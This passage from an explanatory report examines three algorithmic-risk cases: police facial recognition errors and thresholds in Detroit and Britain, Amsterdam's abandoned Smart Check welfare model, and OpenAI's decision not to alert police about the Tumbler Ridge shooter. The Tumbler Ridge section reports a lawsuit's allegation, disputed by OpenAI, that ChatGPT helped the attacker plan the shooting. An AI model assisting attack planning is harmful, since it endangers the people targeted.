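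| 19 million | about 1 in 3 | about 7,900 |

This is an illustration, because the British police database runs on different software and a force can raise the threshold as its database grows. But a larger database also makes the reviewer's job harder, because more strangers among 19 million people will closely resemble the suspect, making the false candidates more convincing.

### Known wrongful arrests in the United States

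Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives the highest recent count, describing Robert Dillon as the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested after a false match. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists at least 14, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the documented total at nine or more in March 2026. Most of the people arrested were Black, though Dillon is white.

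These counts are minimums, because someone who is arrested may never learn that police ran a face search. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches US police make.

A single facial recognition error can do serious harm. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children in Tennessee. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

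### Robert Williams's arrest

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A facial recognition search using a still from the security video flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photo (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). A detective then showed a lineup that included Williams's photo to a security contractor, who had watched the video but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

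Williams was arrested after the software misidentified him and a lineup appeared to confirm the match. A lineup is supposed to test separately whether the suspect is the right person. But the software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness comparing faces with the same video was likely to pick him too. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, calls this "essentially" a rigged lineup in a summary of the case, and ACLU (2024) gives it as one of the reasons for the later rules.

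Detroit had no policy on facial recognition at the time of the search and had not trained its officers in the technology's dangers, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the police department said general policies on technology and arrests had guided its officers.

A standard assessment would probably have called this use risky. Identifying suspects is on the US government's list of presumed high-impact uses, though that list binds only federal agencies. But an assessor who asked whether people reviewed the software's output would have received a reassuring answer, because an analyst, a detective and a witness all looked at the match. None of them had independent evidence that Williams was the thief.

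### What Detroit must now do before an arrest

Williams sued, and the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) attaches them in full:

- Police may search only for suspects in robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home burglary.
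- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any lead.
- The lead report must say that the result is not a positive identification. It must also list anything that makes the image unreliable, and give the dates of the matched person's photos in the database.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
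- A face match plus a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest. There must be further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone records.
- Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

Breaking these rules is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The department must give its civilian oversight board weekly figures on searches and leads. It also had to audit past arrests that followed a face search and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

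The first rule would have barred the search that led to Williams, because shoplifting isn't on the list. This use-category rule is useful, but it wouldn't have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for robbery and carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, because robbery is on the list. By then Detroit already had a rule that a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest, but wrongful arrests happened despite it, as Metro Times points out. In Woodruff's case, the victim had picked her from a photo lineup, so the match was not formally the sole basis. The 2024 rules close that gap by not counting the lineup as corroboration.

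There is little evidence on results since the settlement. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that searches have fallen 91% since 2023. With so many fewer searches, Detroit would probably make fewer wrongful arrests even if officers were no more careful with each match. The drop is therefore better evidence about the limits on when police may search than about the corroboration rule.

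A case in Florence, Kentucky, shows how a corroboration rule can fail. Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit alleges that local police policy treated face matches only as leads, but a detective arrested him for check fraud in 2024 without properly verifying his identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective, for now, the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. The allegations have not gone to trial, but the prospect of personal liability gives officers a reason to follow a rule that their department may not enforce.

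### The British match threshold

The main British dispute is over an earlier step, the threshold. NPL tested the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database using photos of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 images. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. The volunteer was absent in another 3,914 searches, so any candidate it returned was a false match.

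| Threshold | True match found | False match: white people | False match: Asian people | False match: Black people | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches, although it missed more true matches for Black people than for white people. At 0.80, it produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. So the same model can be nearly harmless or badly biased in its false matches, depending on the threshold the police choose.

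The people at risk of a false match are those whose photos are in the database. NPL estimated who would be wrongly ranked as the top candidate if the people in probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women make up about 1% of arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the people wrongly ranked first. White men make up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of that group.

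*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes how police responded to such findings. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier NPL review. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

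NPL's full results, which the Home Office published in December 2025, confirm the bias. The account of the reversal rests on police documents the two reporters saw. Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell them the current threshold, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the true match in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

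The forces had reason to complain. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% cuts the number of searches that return a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2% of true matches, but the test photos were mostly sharp and well posed. A blurred still from a shop camera would tend to score lower, so a high threshold could discard many correct matches along with the false ones. The published figures don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. The police could have estimated this by following up a few hundred of them before changing the threshold back.

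The Home Office relies on human reviewers to catch false matches. An operator and an investigating officer must both examine each candidate, but NPL didn't test how well they spot false ones. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, which is some evidence that the review works, or that British officers look for corroboration more reliably than some American ones. But nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

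NPL's model test found and measured the fault, and the police at first responded sensibly. The failure came when forces that wanted more leads persuaded their own council to undo the fix, without needing approval from any outside body. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, over a year after police chiefs did, despite regular meetings with them and the Home Office, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

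A better model could also have avoided much of the dilemma. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes large improvements in newer versions of the same product. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The department expected a new algorithm to be running in 2026, but now says forces can start adopting it in 2027. As O'Keefe would point out, this one purchase could help every force in the country.

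### Policy changes in 2026

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The pause shows that a force can stop a deployment on its own initiative.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a dedicated law on police facial recognition, after a public consultation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises compulsory independent testing for bias, a legal code of practice and a new watchdog. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases ask a court to stop it from using the technology.

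Compulsory testing would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police already had the test results. The watchdog might have prevented it if forces had been required to report threshold changes to it. The government plans to write the code with the new watchdog, so it could still add this requirement.

### What the police gain

Supporters see facial recognition as a faster way to identify people in pictures, something police have always done. The British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a burglar who pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than seven years for the burglaries and other offences. The Home Office says the technology helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year.

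The most detailed recent figures are for live recognition. Cameras fixed in place in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. That comparison can't show that the cameras caused the fall, since policing and crime may have changed for other reasons. The number of arrests also doesn't show how many led to convictions.

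Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* adds that the Croydon cameras scanned almost half a million faces and, according to London's Metropolitan Police, produced one false alert. The rate of 1 in 6,000 from the earlier example would have produced about 80. The force may have used a smaller watchlist or a stricter setting, but according to Statewatch it had not published its full evaluation. If the figure is right, false matches are a minor problem in a well-run live deployment, and objections to live recognition need other grounds.

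### The case for a ban

Williams told reporters that he was pleased with the new safeguards but would prefer the police not to use facial recognition at all. One argument for his view is that safeguards don't last. Britain's higher threshold lasted about a month. Detroit's promise not to weaken its rules and the court's power to enforce them both expire in June 2028, after four years. The police could then ask the city's oversight board to relax the rules.

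The uses of facial recognition also spread once police have the equipment. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that West Midlands Police talked to its ethics committee about a mobile app and about using drones when maintaining public order.

The other argument applies even if every match is right. Someone who expects the police to identify everyone at a demonstration may stay at home, and a more accurate system gives them more reason to. Dobbe's example of a government persecuting a minority is an extreme version of this. Better thresholds and corroboration rules don't prevent this harm, because it doesn't depend on mistaken matches. The system can discourage protest even if the government arrests no one. The number of people who stay away is hard to measure because they leave no record.

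Correct matches can also lead to police stops that don't end in arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Many people would consider the other 79 stops justified to protect a crowd, but the same method would work equally well with a list of trade union organisers.

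A complete ban would mean giving up the burglary convictions and the searches for missing people, and a legislature could repeal it just as a police force can drop a safeguard. But a ban on live scanning is easier to enforce than a rule requiring careful review, because outsiders can see cameras and purchase contracts but not how long an operator looked at a candidate list.

Detroit's rules combine the two approaches. They forbid police to scan the public through cameras, run searches on video, use mobile facial recognition or check immigration status, whatever safeguards are in place. They also forbid searches based solely on someone's political views or attendance at a lawful event. Police may search still images retrospectively for serious crimes, subject to the sign-offs and the corroboration rule. The word "solely" leaves some room for abuse, since an officer investigating an assault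 at a demonstration could search for many attendees if the officer reasonably suspected each of taking part in the assault.

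## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a full assessment and a live trial

Amsterdam set out to show that a city could select people for fraud checks fairly. From 2019 it developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city knew about the childcare benefits scandal and followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. It then tried the model on real applicants, was unhappy with the results and abandoned it.

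Journalists began following the project before the trial, so they didn't choose it because it had failed. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the city's files in January 2023 and published its findings in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main article is also available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, explains that privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse designed tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

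### What Smart Check predicted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send doubtful ones to an enforcement department. The Smart Check model was supposed to take over this first selection, flagging fewer people while finding more faulty applications. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared more about keeping people out of debt than about catching fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid must return the excess. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

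The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid details, such as postcodes, that can indirectly reveal ethnicity. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects a score.

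A flag meant that an application was "investigation-worthy", a much broader category than fraudulent. Some investigations ended with a request to correct the paperwork. The city admitted that its staff applied the label subjectively, so the model was trained to reproduce judgements that another official might not have made.

Nobody lost benefits automatically. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three human steps. One enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone from the income department made the decision. Staff also received training on how to use the model's output. But an investigation is unpleasant even when it finds no wrongdoing, as more than half of these did. Officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit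 their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed meanwhile.

### The assessments before the trial

The city's preparations included:

- bias tests on both the model and the caseworkers it would replace
- impact assessments covering privacy, human rights and the use of AI
- reviews by the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project
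- advice from outside specialists, including Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who opposed it
- consultation with the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives

This work would probably have earned a high mitigation score on a questionnaire like Canada's. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

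The Participation Council first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021 and in March 2022 advised the city to stop. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, records three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

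The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They did not accept the council's main conclusion. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But its complaint about democratic control was fair, because elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

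### Bias in the first version

In 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Specialists re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong.

To say whether the errors were fair, the city had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse's figures for the first version show how much the choice matters:

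| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the last one. The figures imply that reviewers judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications to need investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When these rates differ between groups, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

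Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

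The city corrected the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had needed investigating and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The retrained model learned a weaker link between risk and the characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share. In tests on existing data, the share of wrong flags was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

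The city published its expectations in its register before the trial. It wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, selected cases better than staff did, and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations.

### What happened in the live trial

The pilot took place in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city says the pilot started in April, while Lighthouse says it ran from June to August.

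Smart Check flagged more people than the city had intended, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also changed direction:

| Selection method | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, in tests | Non-Dutch (30% more) | Men (14% more) |
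| Corrected version, in tests | Little difference | Men |
| Corrected version, in the live trial | Dutch | Women (22% more) |

Lighthouse found that parents were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked for this, and reweighting by nationality had widened the gap.

The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model both biased and ineffective. The trial's design makes the disagreement hard to resolve. According to Lighthouse's technical account, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so caseworkers selected no applications in the old way during those months. Any comparison with caseworkers has to use an earlier period,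 when the applicants may have been different.

### Why the correction didn't last

Reweighting balances a model's errors for a particular set of people, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors will be balanced for the next set.

Suppose a corrected model wrongly flags 15 in 100 Dutch applicants, mostly because they have claimed benefits before, and 15 in 100 non-Dutch applicants, mostly because they have moved house several times. The next year a large employer closes, and many Dutch people who have claimed before apply again with their paperwork in order. The same model might now wrongly flag 20 in 100 Dutch applicants and still 15 in 100 non-Dutch applicants.

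More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were also labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Because faults are so common in such data, a model trained on it will tend to score ordinary applications too high. Lighthouse thinks that the city could easily have reduced the excess flags by raising the threshold, but that the new bias was harder to explain.

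The reweighting can't be the whole explanation, because it addressed only nationality. The model still disadvantaged men after the reweighting but disadvantaged women in the trial, so something else must have changed, perhaps the applicants or the way staff judged them. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Investigators may have cleared these groups more readily, which would make any method of selecting applicants look biased against them.

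Chance may have contributed too. In an invented example where 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 200 of them, a 22% gap would mean about 110 women and 90 men. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes identically, so a trial of 1,600 people might be too small to rule out chance. Chance could also have exaggerated the bias in the earlier tests, in which case correcting all of it would have biased the model in the opposite direction.

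### Whether the city could have known

One reading of the case is that even careful assessment can't foresee how a model will behave on new people. Tests suggested that Smart Check was fair and effective, and several reviewers agreed, but the trial contradicted them. A city that had relied on the tests alone would have put the model into full use in good faith.

Some of these problems were predictable, though. Anyone comparing the training data with the caseworkers' 7% could have suspected that the threshold was too low. De Zwart had warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave it in place for smaller groups, such as migrant women. The city could also have run the corrected model silently on new applications, as a hospital can run a sepsis model without showing staff the alerts. It had done something similar with the first version, and a second silent run might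 have revealed the reversed bias before anyone was investigated because of it.

The assessment still achieved a good deal. It found serious bias in the first version while the errors were harmless, and it measured the caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with software.

### The trial as a safeguard

On the more favourable reading, the process worked. The city limited the trial to a few months, decided beforehand to monitor bias and effectiveness, and would continue only if the results supported it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

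Groot Wassink had reasons to continue. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the promised savings would have repaid that in about three months. De Koning and others wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. A limited trial protects people only if someone is willing to act on a bad result, as Groot Wassink was. In the British police case, by contrast, forces that wanted more leads got a safer threshold reversed within a month.

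Amsterdam's stopping rule had weaknesses. It only determined whether the city would continue after the pilot, so people whom the model wrongly flagged in the last weeks had no more protection than those in the first. It also demanded a certainty that no selection method could provide, including the old one. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the project meant returning to caseworkers with biases of their own. The city had promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation appeared in June 2025. A better rule would have compared the model with caseworkers over the same months and required the city to improve whichever it kept.

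### The objection to the purpose

The Participation Council and De Zwart wanted the city to stop before anyone knew how the model would perform, and they would probably have objected even if it had performed well in the trial. De Zwart doubts that a government can legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It calls for a ban on predicting who will break the rules in social security, policing and migration, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Amnesty argues that profiling treats people as suspects because they resemble a statistical group, and that removing sensitive characteristics doesn't help much because inequality affects so many of the other characteristics. It also says that such systems lack a reliable measure of fraud and often use honest mistakes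 as a substitute. Amnesty argues that human review comes too late because the system has already singled the person out.

Amsterdam's experience supports much of this. The model learned from subjective labels, and wrongly flagged applicants still faced the first official check despite the three human steps. Amnesty also describes cases from nine countries with different institutions, which suggests that an assessor can learn more from the use category than critics of categories tend to admit. But Amnesty drew those cases from research into harmful systems, so they can't show how often such systems do harm.

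Under a ban, the city would also still have to choose whom to investigate. Caseworkers form suspicions from experience too, and in Amsterdam they found faulty applications at about the same rate as the model. Until 2007 the city's policy was to visit every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but intruded on far more people. Random checks would be fairer than selection by caseworkers or the model, but would find fewer errors in the same number of investigations. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without the use of protected characteristics such as gender.

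Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart has suggested that the city build a model to find residents who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That model would also make mistakes, but people it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

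## Chatbot warnings and the police: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Like Amsterdam's alderman, who had the authority to act on a bad result, the people who saw this warning could have passed it to the police, but they decided against it.

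### The confirmed sequence

Much of what is certain comes from a letter to Canada's AI minister by OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026). Together with police statements and later remarks by the company, it gives this sequence:

- June 2025: OpenAI's automated system detected the account. Human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account and made no referral.
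- The following months: OpenAI changed its criteria for referring users to the police.
- 10 February 2026: The attacker killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).
- Later in February: Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account, and told the police.
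- 26 February: O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered it today.
- April: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. He was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Ali, in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, quotes him.

### What the lawsuits allege

The dispute is mainly about how OpenAI reached its decision in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had discussed whether to tell the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of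 safety* (Bond, 2026). Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon said that the investigators and lawyers who set and apply the referral standards report to him, and that public relations played no part. These denials do not settle whether any investigator recommended a referral. No court has tested either account.

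Each version points to a different remedy. If the plaintiffs are right, someone with other interests overruled trained staff who had recognised the danger, much as managers overrode the engineers before the Challenger launch, and OpenAI would need to change who decides. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied the rule in good faith but the rule was too strict, and the company would need to relax it.

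The plaintiffs also blame the model. One of them claims that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting, according to *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). If the plaintiff is right, better testing before release might have helped. But a safety test would score each refusal as a success, even though so many refusals to one person are also a reason for somebody to review the account.

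### The rule for calling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's policy was to refer a user to the police if its reviewers identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The attack came eight months later, so reviewers who saw nothing imminent may have been literally right. Imminence is a sensible test for an emergency call, but it works less well for deciding whether to tell the police about someone at all, because officers with months to act can visit the person, speak to the family and check for firearms.

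O'Leary describes the newer criteria as more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the steps:

1. Automated tools flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context and decides whether to dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
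3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI has therefore kept the word "imminent" but now interprets it more loosely. The company also promised Canada a direct contact for its police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems.

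O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had worked on the new criteria "several months" earlier, so at least some of that work came before the attack. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old criteria. Such a review might have led OpenAI to report this account to the police in time, and it would have taken much less work than monitoring every user.

Closing the account was also a weak response to a person who might be dangerous. A ban stops someone from using the product but doesn't warn anyone else, and it can leave the company unable to see what the person does next. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who opened new accounts, but it didn't find the second account until after the attack.

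Outsiders had little chance of correcting the decision. A banned user can appeal to OpenAI, but nobody can appeal against a decision not to call the police, since only the company knows about it. The police could not easily have asked for the conversations either. OpenAI's (2025) rules for police requests require a legal order, such as a warrant, and enough information to identify the account, which police would struggle to provide if they didn't know about the conversations.

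### What a standard assessment would have covered

Under the EU AI Act, an assessor would probably not have classed a general chatbot as high-risk. The main duty would have been to tell people they were talking to a machine, and the underlying model would have had separate rules. OpenAI's capability thresholds wouldn't have covered a shooting like this one, because they apply only to new risks that could kill far more people.

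The list of prohibited uses did better, and the process worked by the standards of a usage policy. OpenAI's policy banned using its tools for violence, its software detected a breach, and its staff closed the account.

None of these methods shows when a company should call the police. Capability doesn't help, because the warning was in what the user wrote and a less capable chatbot would have received it too. The use category doesn't help either, because a general assistant also receives crime novels, history homework and angry messages from people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose two companies offer the same chatbot. One has trained threat assessors and a police contact in every country where it operates, while the other has software that closes accounts automatically. Only the first company could have warned the RCMP, even though the use category and capability are the same for both.

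An organisational assessment, such as one based on NIST's framework, would have come closer to finding the weakness, because assessors would have asked who handles dangerous conversations. But OpenAI could have shown them a detector, human reviewers and a referral threshold, and most assessors would probably have been satisfied. To find the weakness, they would have had to test the threshold on sample cases, including a user who seems serious but mentions no date.

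### Why an accurate detector still produces false reports

The strongest practical argument for a strict threshold comes from the base rate, the share of users who are planning an attack. O'Leary says OpenAI's products have hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 500 of them, one in a million, are planning serious violence in a given year. Suppose also that an automated detector catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

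The detector finds 450 of the 500 real threats. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless people, which is about 500,000 because there are so many of them. For the same reason, facial recognition becomes less reliable as the database grows.

Human review reduces the problem but can't remove it. In the table, reviewers with a loose threshold forward 90% of the real threats they see and 1% of the false ones, while a strict threshold lowers these figures to 50% and 0.1%.

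| Procedure | Real threats reported | False reports | False reports per real threat | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every automated flag | 450 | 500,000 | About 1,100 | 50 |
| Human review, loose threshold | 405 | 5,000 | About 12 | 95 |
| Human review, strict threshold | 225 | 500 | About 2 | 275 |

Nearly a third of the reports made under the strict threshold are correct, but it misses more than half of the people planning an attack. The loose threshold catches another 180 of them but adds 4,500 false reports, or 25 for each additional real threat. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens to harmless people whom the company reports, and on how often the police can stop someone dangerous.

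The workload also depends on the procedure. If 3% of the users were Canadian, reporting every flag would send Canadian police about 15,000 reports a year, or 41 a day. Under the loose threshold, they would receive about 160 a year, few enough for a small national unit to investigate properly.

All of these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true base rate. If 5,000 users were planning attacks instead of 500, there would be roughly a tenth as many false reports for each real threat. Dividing reports into real and false is also too simple, because some people who would never carry out an attack are still in crisis and might benefit from a visit from the right person.

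### Privacy and over-reporting

Soon after the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company balances privacy against public safety and tries to avoid unintended consequences from overly broad referrals to police (CGTN, 2026). People tell chatbots things they haven't told anyone else. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may stop typing them, and would then miss the chatbot's suggestion to seek help.

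A mistaken report can also do harm, by sending armed officers to the home of a novelist or a person with a mental illness who has no intention of hurting anyone. A company with users worldwide also has to decide which police to trust. In a country that treats protest as terrorism, a duty to report "threats" would mean reporting dissidents to the police.

One reply is that much of the privacy loss has already happened by the time anyone considers a referral. OpenAI's software scans conversations, and its staff had reviewed this account. A duty to report that applied only after a human reviewer had found a serious threat would require no additional scanning. However, some users object to the existing review. OpenAI is defending itself against claims that it reported too little, and also against a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside contractors read millions of conversations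 without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

Companies also have options besides calling the police or doing nothing. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let it notify parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it announced a similar feature for adults, who can name a trusted contact. These alerts carry less risk of an armed confrontation than calling the police. But users or their families have to set them up in advance, and a relative can be among the people in danger, as two were in Tumbler Ridge.

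The argument for taking some discretion away from companies rests on their incentives. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs a nonprofit that identifies AI risks, told Bond that the only people who examine the companies' safety systems are those who profit from them. Referring a user to the police may bring bad publicity and alarm other users, while staying silent usually does the company no harm. Marple left before the Tumbler Ridge decision and has no special knowledge of it, but the argument about incentives holds even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

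### The precedent of the CyberTipline

US law already requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works out which police force is responsible and passes them on. OpenAI sent the CyberTipline about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. In the same six months, it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account, a decision the law left entirely to the company.

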